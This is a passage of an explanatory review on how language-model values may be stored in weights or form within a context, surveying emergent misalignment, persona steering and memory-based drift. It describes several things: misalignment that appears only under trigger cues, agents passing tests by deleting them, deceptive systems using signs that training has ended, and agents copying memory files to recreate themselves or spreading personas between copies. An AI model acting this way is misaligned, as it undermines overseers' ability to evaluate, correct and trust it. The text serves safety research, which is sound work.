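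In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues looked for a direction that represents preference itself. They had Gemma-3-27B choose between two tasks at a time, scored how much it favoured each task, and found a direction that predicted these scores. Adding this direction to the text of one task and subtracting it from the text of the other changed how often the model chose the first task from about 1% to 99%.

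The same direction worked when the model played other characters. Harmless tasks scored higher along it than harmful ones when Gemma played the Assistant, but lower when a prompt gave Gemma an evil persona. Steering along the direction made the evil persona more evil, but did not measurably do the same to the Assistant. Averaged over six personas, steering changed how often the model chose a task from about 5% to 95%.

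Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of the shared preferences one might expect if a single agent were playing all the characters. The characters do share part of the mechanism for ranking options. The context determines what that mechanism ranks highly, which is close to what the third position claims. But a prompt that names an evil character may only retrieve preferences learned in pretraining, and the experiment did not test whether experience within a context can form new ones.

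### Misalignment from narrow training

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it is another way to study how values are stored. Betley and colleagues found that when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, it also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

According to the persona account, someone who slips security holes into other people's code is probably malicious or careless in other ways too, so training on such code makes the model's Assistant more like that sort of person. The result changes when the user asks for insecure code, because writing it is then just helpful.

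Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found evidence for this in a model's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, each with its own direction. They compared GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice, selected the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most, and tested what each did. One of them, which they call the toxic persona, is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding its direction to the activations made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from those of the misaligned models suppressed their bad behaviour. Training on about 200 harmless examples also restored good behaviour in a model that had been trained on insecure code.

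In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) confirmed in four open models that a single feature can change how often a model gives misaligned answers. Adding one feature raised the share of misaligned answers to 62%, more than any of their fine-tuning did, and subtracting another reduced it to about 1%. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect. The features that worked varied in the kind of misalignment they produced. In one model, one feature produced boasts about ruling the world and another produced strict rules about how women should behave.

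The apparent cures may only make the misalignment harder to find. *Conditional misalignment* tested models on ordinary questions and on versions that resembled the bad training data. In one experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

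| Model and training | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt | Misaligned answers, prompt with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | 0% | 8.7% (a fishing trip) |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 22.3% (answer as a Python string) |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Under 2.1% | 31.2% (answer as a Python string) |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% (material for a class) |
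| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless examples | Near 0% | 0.41% (answer as a Python string) |

These are real cases of model B. An evaluator who used only ordinary prompts would conclude that the training had done no harm. The last row is more reassuring because the later training removed nearly all the remaining misalignment.

The cues can be superficial. Some models learned to identify as Hitler in training that included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". After training, they often identified as Hitler even when told never to adopt unexpected characters, although the rate varied greatly between training runs. If the models had adopted a character based on what the context implied about the speaker, the opposite instruction should have had the opposite effect.

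### An ordinary explanation

In August 2026, Li and colleagues argued in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that such results are ordinary generalisation. A model trained on bad answers gives bad answers to questions similar to those it was trained on, and it gives fewer bad answers as the questions become less similar.

They measured resemblance inside the model before the harmful training. Let h be its activation for a test question and μ its average activation over the training questions. The distance is

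d = 1 − cos(h, μ),

which is 0 when the two point in the same direction and 1 when they are unrelated. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of the later answers was −0.73. For the original models it was only −0.07, so the distance was not simply picking out questions that invite bad answers. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and chose the layer with the best fit, so the prediction for a single question is probably less accurate.

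The form of the training data mattered as well as its content. Rewriting medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, cut the misalignment by about half on average. Similarly, Vetter and colleagues found that human-written documents about villains did not reliably make models misaligned, but questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did.

Li and colleagues also dispute that all misaligned models share one internal direction. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar, but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, whereas removing the insecure-code direction instead raised them to 15.3%.

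When Li and colleagues told models to be evil, or showed them eight evil answers, harmfulness no longer fell with distance from the training data. This is good evidence that fine-tuning doesn't simply switch on the character that a prompt would. It is weaker evidence against persona explanations in general, because fine-tuning could strengthen a character in only some contexts.

Distance is better at predicting where misalignment will appear than at explaining what form it takes. A model trained on insecure code expressed malice when asked about other things, though it might have become merely incompetent. The persona account explains this better, while the ordinary account better explains why a fishing trip or a Python string should trigger the malice.

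In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) propose that the cause is instead a conflict between what a model believes and what it learns to say. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to harmless mathematics problems. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% when the training answers were slightly wrong to over 60% when they were most wrong. After training, the model gave wrong answers, but on multiple-choice questions it still assigned higher probabilities to the right ones.

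The researchers then trained the model either on instructions to assert false news events or on descriptions of a world in which those events were true. For 11 of 12 events, the second method led to less misalignment, apparently because the model came closer to believing what it said. This fits the persona account fairly well, since someone who states a falsehood they believe is mistaken rather than lying. But checking the training data for character directions did not predict which method would do more harm.

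### What would separate the positions

Preferences that stay the same whichever character the model plays would be evidence that its values are stored in the weights. The coin toss and the flattened stories are small examples. The reversal that Gilg and colleagues found is evidence against a strong version of this view, at least for prompted characters in the models they tested. The version in which a shoggoth hides its goals until the right moment is hard to test, because it is compatible with almost any result so far.

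If context selects among stored characters, traits should change together and quickly, along directions that already existed after pretraining. Much of the evidence fits this, including the Assistant Axis and the toxic persona. But this view overlaps with the view that values are stored in the weights, since Marks and colleagues also think that post-training writes the Assistant's traits there. Their view and the milder version of the first position make different predictions mainly when something pushes the model out of its usual character.

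*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* gives a formula that treats context and internal directions as changes to a single belief, so the two may also work through a common mechanism. But the formula doesn't show whether that belief is about a stored character or is the beginning of a new value.

To support the third position, researchers would have to give two copies of the same model different long histories that never state a value or name a character. One copy might work for months with a partner who keeps promises, and the other with a partner who breaks them. Both would then face the same choices, unlike any in their histories. If values had formed in context, the copies should choose differently in a consistent way, and the difference should grow with experience and persist when their role changes. It should also persist when they are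 told to treat the history as someone else's. The bad advice that Liu and colleagues elicited from Gemini did not persist under that instruction.

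## What follows for alignment if values form within a context?

If a model can form values from its experience within a context, then training settles only part of what the model will pursue. The case for worrying about this rests on a comparison with human history:

1. Evolution, a slow process that favoured reproduction, produced brains that learn quickly.
2. People who learned with those brains came to pursue aims other than reproduction.
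3. Training, a slow process that favours low error and high reward, produces networks that learn quickly in context.
4. Whatever led human aims away from reproduction also operates when a trained network learns in context.
5. Therefore, the aims a model forms in context may depart from those that training rewarded.

Proponents often leave the fourth premise unstated, and critics mostly attack it. Some also dispute the second premise, because our species has done very well so far by evolutionary standards, with about eight billion humans compared with at most about 300,000 chimpanzees. But a large population doesn't show what individuals want. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, points out that people who really wanted to spread their genes would offer their life savings for the chance to donate sperm.

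### Learned optimisers and the sharp left turn

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the worry its usual form. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent is an optimiser that searches for weights. The network it finds may also be an optimiser, with an objective that no programmer wrote.

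If every door in the training mazes is red, an agent that has learned to reach doors will score as well as one that has learned to reach red things. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the second agent will navigate skilfully to the furniture instead of the doors. Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution as another illustration, but add that they don't expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny.

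They also offer a simple model of when training will produce a network that optimises for itself. Suppose that there are N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own strategy. Training can supply P bits of optimisation, where one bit halves the set of candidate strategies. It costs f(x) bits to build a network that can do x bits of optimisation while it runs. Training has to divide what remains among all N situations, but the network can apply its x bits to whichever one it faces. Each situation therefore gets

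(P − f(x)) / N + x.

The table shows the best choice of x for invented values, P = 10,000 and f(x) = x².

| Kinds of situation | Bits from training, per situation | Bits while running | Share done while running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 997.5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 75 | 50 | 40% |
| 200 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

Language models are trained on enormously varied text, so by this reasoning much of their adaptation should happen in context. Hubinger and colleagues also expected networks that can store intermediate results to be more likely to become optimisers, and a context window lets a model store them. But they thought that using far more compute for training than for running the model would favour fixed heuristics over optimisation.

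A model can learn in context without being an optimiser in this sense. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* describes gradient descent in the forward pass as a very clear case of a learned optimiser, but there is little evidence that language models run it. However, an agent that writes out several plans and picks the one that best serves the goal in its prompt is searching, regardless of what its layers compute, and its objective comes partly from the context.

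Nate Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicts a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training but its good behaviour does not. He draws an analogy with human evolution. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. When people became able to reason about genetic fitness, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms. Soares argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and get things done, which serve any goal equally well, but that nothing comparable pulls a system's goals towards the ones its developers intended.

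In a sharp left turn within a context, a model would work out powerful new strategies during a long task and drop the restraints it started with. The prediction is hard to test in advance because Soares expects models to do well on moral questions before the turn, so he doesn't count their good answers as evidence against it. He admits that this is inconvenient.

### Pope's three conditions

Pope thinks the human leap had causes that AI development lacks. On this account, human abilities took off because culture began to preserve some of what people were already learning. Before culture, death erased nearly all of it. At two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in 20 years, while evolution makes one small change per generation. Even if culture saved only one part in 10,000 of that learning, knowledge would accumulate about 100,000 times faster than genetic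 change.

Pope argues that AI developers would repeat those causes only if they created an inner learner whose own objective doesn't refer to human values, gave it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run without supervision. He compares the brain's learning to training a model's weights, so applying his conditions to in-context learning goes beyond his essay.

The brain meets the condition about a separate objective, because its reward circuits respond to things like sweetness and pain, not to genetic fitness. In-context learning has no such built-in reward. In the small transformers that carried out gradient descent in context, this learning reduced the same kind of prediction error as training did. A language model also begins every session with detailed knowledge of what people value, whereas no early human had a concept of genetic fitness that evolution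 could have turned into a goal.

But a context can also supply an objective. The trading agents pursued profit because that was the goal in their prompt, and some kept pursuing it after the prompt changed. An agent that receives a score after each attempt at a task has something like a reward circuit in its context, and that score may leave out most of what people care about.

Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that Pope's conditions are too strict. For example, Pope requires developers to create the inner optimiser deliberately, but the danger depends only on whether it exists. Pope answered that he was describing the conditions that would reproduce the human case and that misalignment could have other causes. If he is right, the fourth premise fails and human history gives no reason to accept the conclusion, but the conclusion could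 still be true for reasons specific to language models.

The two also disagree about how much evidence one case provides. Fast learners may have a general tendency to depart from the aims of the process that built them, and the human case supports this only to the extent that the tendency would make the human outcome more likely. Pope thinks the peculiarities of evolution made that outcome almost certain with or without the tendency, so it should change nobody's mind. If the outcome were instead half as likely without the tendency as with it, someone who gave the tendency a 20% chance should raise that to 33%. Mowshowitz's view is closer to this second case. He notes that we would surely have drawn some conclusion if humans had remained devoted to reproduction.

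### How much learning happens in a context?

A single context provides far fewer than the billions of learning steps that the condition requires. If each token counts as one step, Pope's 20 years of brain updates contain about 1,200 times as many steps as a full window of a million tokens. Training, the outer process, is also much larger than evolution's one change per generation. The version of Llama 3 that Patel discussed had trained on 15 million times as many tokens as such a window holds.

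Reinforcement learning on long tasks narrows the gap somewhat. If a model works for 100,000 tokens and then receives a single score, the outer process has one signal for a long stretch of inner activity, as evolution did. But that stretch is still 12,000 times shorter than Pope's figure.

For models that reason and act at length, it is no longer safe to assume that developers spend the vast majority of their compute on training. One of Pope's readers relied on that assumption when summarising his case, concluding that even keeping everything models learn in context would not create a learning process stronger than gradient descent. Processing a token in training takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as in use, so training on 15 trillion tokens takes about as much compute as processing 45 trillion tokens in use. A million agents that each handled a million tokens a day would reach that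 total in 45 days. However, no single learner benefits from the combined compute as long as the agents' sessions stay separate.

Mowshowitz questions why the ratio must be in the billions, since an inner learner only needs to be better than the outer process at whatever matters in the situation. The experiments on bad examples support him, because two pieces of reckless advice were enough to affect Gemini's answers on other subjects. A very small amount of context can change behaviour a lot if training has prepared the model to respond to it.

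Pope's argument is stronger for abilities than for behaviour. He expects prompting to work best in situations like those the model has already seen, because training has fixed the set of possible responses that prompting draws on. He therefore doubts that in-context learning alone could produce an explosion in general intelligence. Recent gains in games and mathematics show that models can improve a lot within a context, but the largest gains still come with new training.

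The researcher Jan Kulveit disputes the history behind Pope's estimate. Many animals already learn from their parents by imitation, and in parts of the monkey cortex about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another do the same thing. If passing on more learning had been so valuable, Kulveit argues, evolution would probably have exploited it earlier. Perhaps a particular piece of content made the difference. He imagines a world where repeating one string of 128 bits casts a spell that gives its user a large advantage. Creatures there might have been able to pass on plenty of learning for ages without benefiting from it until one of them found the string.

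In a model's context, 128 bits is about eight tokens. Kulveit's example is a fantasy, but it shows why counting updates or compute can't rule out sudden change. He concludes that nobody understands the human case well enough to rule it out either. He also argues, in the optimists' favour, that evolution kept brains mostly in line with reproduction in every species except ours.

### Training on what happens after learning

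Natural selection could not monitor a person's learning and correct it as it happened. Byrnes illustrates this with a fictional demigod, Ev, who designs human drives, tests them in the Africa of 100,000 years ago, and doesn't look again until 2025. Developers can check on an AI system much more often, and Byrnes thinks that supervising it while it runs would make a considerable difference.

They can also train the inner learning directly. In post-training, a model often reads a long context or works through a task before it produces the behaviour that developers score. If c is the initial context, y the model's output and R the score, a common form of reinforcement learning changes the weights θ in the direction

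E[ R(c, y) · Σ ∇log p_θ(y_t | c, y_1, …, y_{t−1}) ].

E stands for the average over many attempts. Each term concerns the probability of one token given everything that came before it, including whatever the model has learned by then. Suppose an agent discovers halfway through a task that it can pass a test by deleting it, and deletes it. If the attempt gets a low score, the update makes deletion less likely for a model that has just made this discovery, so the training shapes what the model does with its new knowledge.

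Evolution also acted on learned behaviour, but only through the number of surviving descendants. Pope stresses that an optimiser with access to a system's internals controls it better than one that acts only on results, even if nobody understands those internals. Gradient descent has that access, which evolution lacked. This is the strongest reason to reject the fourth premise.

The method corrects behaviour only in the contexts that training includes. If the longest training attempt takes 100,000 tokens and the deployed window holds a million, developers have never scored the model's behaviour in the last nine-tenths of the window. Real contexts may also contain hostile messages or weeks of odd results that no training task resembled. As in the maze example, a model that is honest only in tasks of ordinary length would earn the same scores as one that is always honest. Hubinger and colleagues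 list longer running times and additional memories among the signs a deceptive system could use to tell that training was over.

Alignment is harder for agents because they write much of their own context. Byrnes describes progress as a loop in which someone generates ideas, selects the good ones and builds on them. Each round creates new options, which take the learner further from the conditions it was trained in. In early 2025, he thought available models did little of this by themselves and could accumulate results during use only within a context window. Models have since become much better at building on their own work within a context, which makes his concern more pressing.

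Trained values might hold up anyway, because people usually find it easier to judge an outcome than to bring it about. Byrnes, for example, does not know how to make a super-plague, but he firmly opposes making one. A model could likewise apply what it knows of human preferences to strategies nobody has thought of yet. Byrnes accepts this for a model that is robustly motivated to respect those preferences, but he doubts that the motivation would survive repeated changes in the model's ideas and options.

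The experiments on drift give both sides some support. Some models kept to their goals much better than others, and training on longer contexts helped the effect of one steering method last, so training can make behaviour more stable. But Gemini's reckless answers show that ordinary post-training can leave gaps even in short contexts. Mowshowitz's comment on supervision fits these results. Celibate religious orders stayed small because their members had no children, so reproduction did limit culture, but too weakly to keep it in line. Supervision of a model could likewise be too weak to keep it in line.

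### Consequences within a single session

Evaluators need to sample contexts as well as models. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of long contexts. An evaluator who collects 100 answers in each of 100 contexts has a 37% chance of missing every bad context, and collecting more answers per context doesn't reduce that chance. Collecting one answer in each of 10,000 contexts would almost certainly find some. If the problem affects one context in a thousand, evaluators need about 3,000 contexts for a 95% chance of finding a case, which is three billion tokens if each context is a million tokens long.

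Random sampling therefore takes too many samples to find rare problems. Evaluators can instead search for contexts likely to cause problems, or start from records of real use. They can also copy a session at several points and ask each copy the same questions, which shows when a change began without affecting the original.

Developers can also read a context. Given the weights, the text in it, including any written reasoning that users don't see, determines everything the model has learned since the session began. If an agent starts to behave badly, an investigator can remove one passage at a time and rerun the model to find the cause. Reading the text doesn't always reveal its effect, though. Few readers would have predicted Gemini's wider misbehaviour from a few pieces of bad financial advice. A full context window also takes a person a long time to read, and agents may write notes in their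 own notation.

Resetting the context removes whatever values formed in it, along with everything useful the model learned there. It doesn't recall emails the agent has sent or revert code it has changed. A more selective remedy is to keep the context but change how the model interprets it, as with the system message instructing Gemini to treat the harmful examples as untrusted evidence. Developers could also end sessions before they exceed the lengths used in training.

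The same openness to context lets people teach a model good values through its context. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) study how demonstrations and instructions can align a model with human preferences without changing its weights, in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* They divide the context into format, system prompt and examples, and remove parts to see what each contributes. Revising what a model is taught this way is quicker than retraining it. If an agent discovers an option that its developers hadn't foreseen, someone can tell it how to weigh that option before it acts.

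That works only while people keep up with the agent, and Byrnes expects them to stop being involved as systems become more autonomous. The rest of the context also influences the model, and values taught by a prompt faded in several of the experiments on drift. Post-training can help by rewarding models for following such instructions late in long, difficult sessions. A reset is a reliable fix only if the agent has saved nothing that a later session will read.

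## What changes when lessons learned in context are kept?

A model that loses its context after every session is like a person who keeps repeating their first day at work. A longer context only makes that day longer. If some of what the model learns carries over, its sessions begin to form a history in which a mistake today can affect its work next month. This makes the comparison with a human lifetime more plausible. It also makes the worry about values more serious, because ending a session no longer removes the values that formed during it.

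*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares models' usual memory tools to an amnesic patient's diary, which changes nothing in the brain. Researchers are also working on ways to store the lessons inside the network.

### Notes for the next session

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum post, describes a method that uses only text. When a model finishes a task, it writes a few short memories, such as "the company prefers to communicate in German", and detailed documentation of what it did and learned. Every later session starts with the memories in context, and the model looks up the documentation when needed.

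The post estimates how long a model could keep adding memories before its context window fills. Suppose a task takes up half of a million-token window, and the model does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of memories after each. The memories would fill the other half in 50 days, or in 500 days if the model added only 1,000 tokens a day. By then a newer model could take over the memories and compress them, so the lessons of one job would pass from model to model without any training on the job itself.

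Writing good notes is difficult because the model has to judge what a fresh copy of itself wouldn't know. Using them is difficult too, and the post reports that Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up irrelevant ones. The post suggests training both skills together. A model would write notes after a task, and new copies would use them on the same task, similar tasks and unrelated ones. The reward would depend on how well all the copies did, with a penalty for long notes. The unrelated tasks would teach the model when to ignore a note. Nobody had tested this particular scheme when the post appeared.

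### Compressing a history into parameters

McDermott, Heath and Parhi (2026), in *Position*, object that notes preserve experiences without turning them into general knowledge, and that an agent can't reread a lifetime of notes before every action. Ordinary attention doesn't solve this, because its cache grows with every token. Discarding the less important tokens fails when an answer depends on the whole history. For example, suppose x is 5, y is set to x + 5, x then changes to 3, and z is set to y + x. Then z is 13, but a system that had discarded the change to x would answer 15.

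They argue for parametric attention, which replaces the cache with a small learner of fixed size. For each token, the learner adjusts its parameters φ to predict the value v_t from the key k_t:

φ_t = φ_{t−1} − β_t ∇L(φ_{t−1}; k_t, v_t)

Here L is the prediction error and β_t is the step size. The learner's prediction for a later token's query replaces a lookup in the cache. Fast weights are the simplest case, and newer versions use a small neural network as the learner, but the transformer's main weights stay fixed.

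A learner that keeps new lessons can lose old ones. If the learner is a single matrix, its rank limits how many unrelated pairs it can store exactly. Each step also reduces the error on only the newest pair, so it can overwrite older ones. Catastrophic forgetting in ordinary training has the same cause, because many lessons share the same weights and the gradient for a new lesson doesn't reflect the old ones unless the training data still include them. Some designs therefore compute the error over a window of recent tokens, or store difficult examples and train on them again.

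Another remedy is to let different weights change at different speeds. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports an experiment with this design, Hope, in which models learned Manchu and then Kalamang within a context. Models using ordinary in-context learning lost most of their Manchu when they learned Kalamang, while those with three levels of changing weights did almost as well as when they had only one language to learn. But most tests of such methods have used models with no more than about eight billion weights, and McDermott and colleagues acknowledge that capacity and the computation needed for updates still limit the methods.

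### Turning a document into a change of weights

Other methods change the main weights. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, build on context distillation, in which a model learns to answer without a document as it would with the document in its context. If c is the document, x a question and y an answer, training looks for new weights θ_c that minimise the average of

KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_{θ_c}(y | x) ).

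This took more than 100 seconds for a short passage, because the method has to generate questions and then take many gradient steps. Charakorn and colleagues instead trained a second network on about 3.2 million texts to produce the weight change directly. For each matrix W that it alters, this network outputs two thin matrices, B and A, and the new matrix is

W′ = W + αBA,

where α sets the strength of the change. Such an addition is called a LoRA adapter. For a matrix of 2,000 by 9,000 numbers, an adapter of rank 8 needs only 88,000 numbers instead of 18 million.

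The researchers tested this on a version of Google's Gemma with two billion weights. On questions about short passages, the model with an adapter reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its context, and making the adapter took less than a second. On three sets of longer documents, it reached between 48% and 86%. A version trained only to recall a four-digit number could do so almost perfectly when the number was buried in 40,000 tokens of filler, five times the length of the model's context window.

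The adapters also interfered with the model's existing knowledge. Charakorn and colleagues turned an unrelated sentence, "You are a useful assistant", into an adapter and asked the model questions without the relevant passages. It scored 0.096, compared with 0.201 when the sentence was in its context instead. The slower form of distillation did not cause this damage. The researchers suspect the cause was the second network's training, in which every question was about the document. Removing the adapter restores the original weights, so this forgetting is reversible, but a model that kept adding adapters for years would need a way to prevent it.

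In-context learning may help reduce catastrophic forgetting. In a 2026 conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan presented tests of the idea that context helps a network infer which task it is doing, so that training can change the weights more selectively. This agrees with what Russin and colleagues found about blocked practice.

### What products remember at the end of 2026

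Vonk's *Which AI assistant?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and Perplexity can all remember things from earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (June 2026) describes a background process that combines a user's past chats into a memory and keeps it up to date. For example, after a trip, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to the past tense. Users can read and correct a summary.

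Claude's memory is a list of short files, sorted by topic, which users can read, edit or delete. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, from August, explains that ordinary chats and Cowork, its agent for longer tasks, share these files. Memory is on by default for individual users, but it leaves out subjects such as health, religion and politics unless the user chooses to include them.

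These products save text instead of retraining the model for each user. Separate weights for every user would be expensive, because providers save money by processing many people's requests together on one set of weights. The saved text is an interpretation of what users said. In *A Durable Synthesis of You*, Gaertner (2026) discusses a Google tool that moves memories from other assistants into Gemini, and observes that such a log contains more of a system's interpretation of what people meant than of what they said.

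### New beliefs and old goals

A saved belief can change what an agent does even if its goals stay the same. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Herd (2025) gives the example of a child who becomes vegetarian after learning that meat comes from killed animals. An agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people might similarly conclude that some animals or AI systems count as people. If it stored that conclusion, it would apply the same goals very differently from then on.

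An evaluator who asked this agent whether it cared about people would get the same answer before and after. The change would show only in choices that depend on who counts as a person. Herd thinks such learning is hard to prevent because it can't be neatly separated from useful learning, such as learning which folder a report belongs in.

A change of this kind need not be a mistake, since the vegetarian child learned a fact. But an agent cannot simply observe who counts as a person, and a short note may preserve its conclusion without the reasoning. The agent would then start a later session with a belief it could not check.

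### How values could change on the job

The 2026 forum post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways an agent's values could change after release. In the first, developers lose control over what the agent learns. They can choose post-training tasks carefully, but a deployed agent learns from whatever its work rewards. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and people in sales often become more manipulative. An agent that learned from its sales figures might too. One possible safeguard is a little character training each day before the agent returns to work.

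An agent could also revise its values by reflecting on them. The researcher Richard Ngo uses the term "value systematisation" for coming to see one's values as special cases of something simpler and broader, as when someone moves from everyday morality to utilitarianism. An agent might start reflecting because helpfulness and honesty conflict in a task and it has to rank them. Developers may also encourage reflection. Anthropic, for example, writes in its constitution for Claude that it hopes Claude will examine its core values and endorse them. An agent without memory loses such reflections when the session ends, but one that saves them can build on them. Several researchers disagree about whether agents will reflect on their goals in this way.

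The third route is the spread of values from one copy of a model to another. Some AI personas already spread indirectly, by persuading users to post text that brings out the same persona in other chats. Copies that share a memory could influence each other without human help. Alex Mallen argues that values that include a wish for long-term influence are especially likely to spread, because they give an agent a reason to pass them on. A shared memory could do for models what culture, on Pope's account, did for people, but it would preserve bad lessons as well as good ones.

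The post argues that all of this is much more dangerous if the updates are unreadable and unbounded. An unbounded update can take an agent arbitrarily far from the version developers tested. When the lessons are in text, a monitor can look for signs of a changed goal, a filter can check what the agent has kept, and developers can delete memories. One disadvantage of text is that an agent can copy its files to recreate its personality elsewhere without stealing any weights.

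Memory also makes testing harder. Evaluators would have to imitate months of experience in which each event leads to the next, or keep retesting agents already in use. Chan points out that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single model that doesn't change.

The post also describes benefits. Overseers can monitor an agent's readable memories as well as its reasoning and actions. If the agent can learn continually, developers may be able to correct a fault soon after it appears. An honest agent that remembers what it did can explain its decisions better.

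### Is text enough?

*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that memory stored as text is enough for most purposes. Documentation can hold what an agent needs to know about a particular company, and general ability improves with each new model. People have to consolidate memories in the cortex because they can hold so little in mind at once, but a model with a huge context window may not need to. If Byrnes is right that new understanding has to be in the weights, the limits of text memory would matter most in research that builds one new field on another. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* also finds it plausible that readable memory could be enough for most office work, while the hardest research might require changing the weights.

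People can inspect memories stored as text, but the text may be inaccurate or hard to read. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising can distort a memory, for instance by changing how strong a preference appears. If each rewrite had a 98% chance of preserving a qualification, the chance that it survived 50 rewrites would be about 36%. Training models to write short notes could also lead to dense shorthand that people can't easily read, a risk that *Prosaic Continual Learning* acknowledges.

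Reading a note doesn't always reveal its effect, so *DriftGuard* (2026) compares runs of an agent that differ in a stored memory. It checks whether the agent chooses a different tool, gives the tool different instructions or acts in a different order, and then whether the difference affects security or the result of the task. A lesson spread across many weights is much harder to isolate than a note, so storing lessons as text remains safer where it works well enough.

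### Values before and after long use

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that measured a model's values before and after months of use with memory. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) notes that research has focused on short tasks and single outputs. It also warns that users may not notice gradual drift, because the system can seem more and more attuned to them as it changes.

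In the closest experiment, from *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), agents carried out the same tasks with no memory, with neutral memories and with biased ones, five times each. The biased memories led every model tested to choose worse settings for its tools. This also happened when standard memory software decided what to store and retrieve, and when only a small fraction of the retrieved memories were biased. The experiment shows that memories can affect decisions they should have no bearing on. However, it measured tool settings, not values, and the researchers designed the biased memories to cause the problem.

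*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports a simulation by Lam and colleagues in which agents' behaviour diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions. The survey treats this as a rough estimate. The simulation assumed that behaviour spreads out at random as experience accumulates, so it can suggest how fast agents would drift under that assumption, but not whether real agents drift.

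Herd pointed out in 2025 that researchers could test this with existing memory systems in simple text-based worlds, even if the agents weren't good at their tasks. They could give an agent the same choices with its accumulated memory, with a neutral memory of the same length, and with none. Comparing the first two would separate the effect of what the agent had learned from that of having more text in its context.
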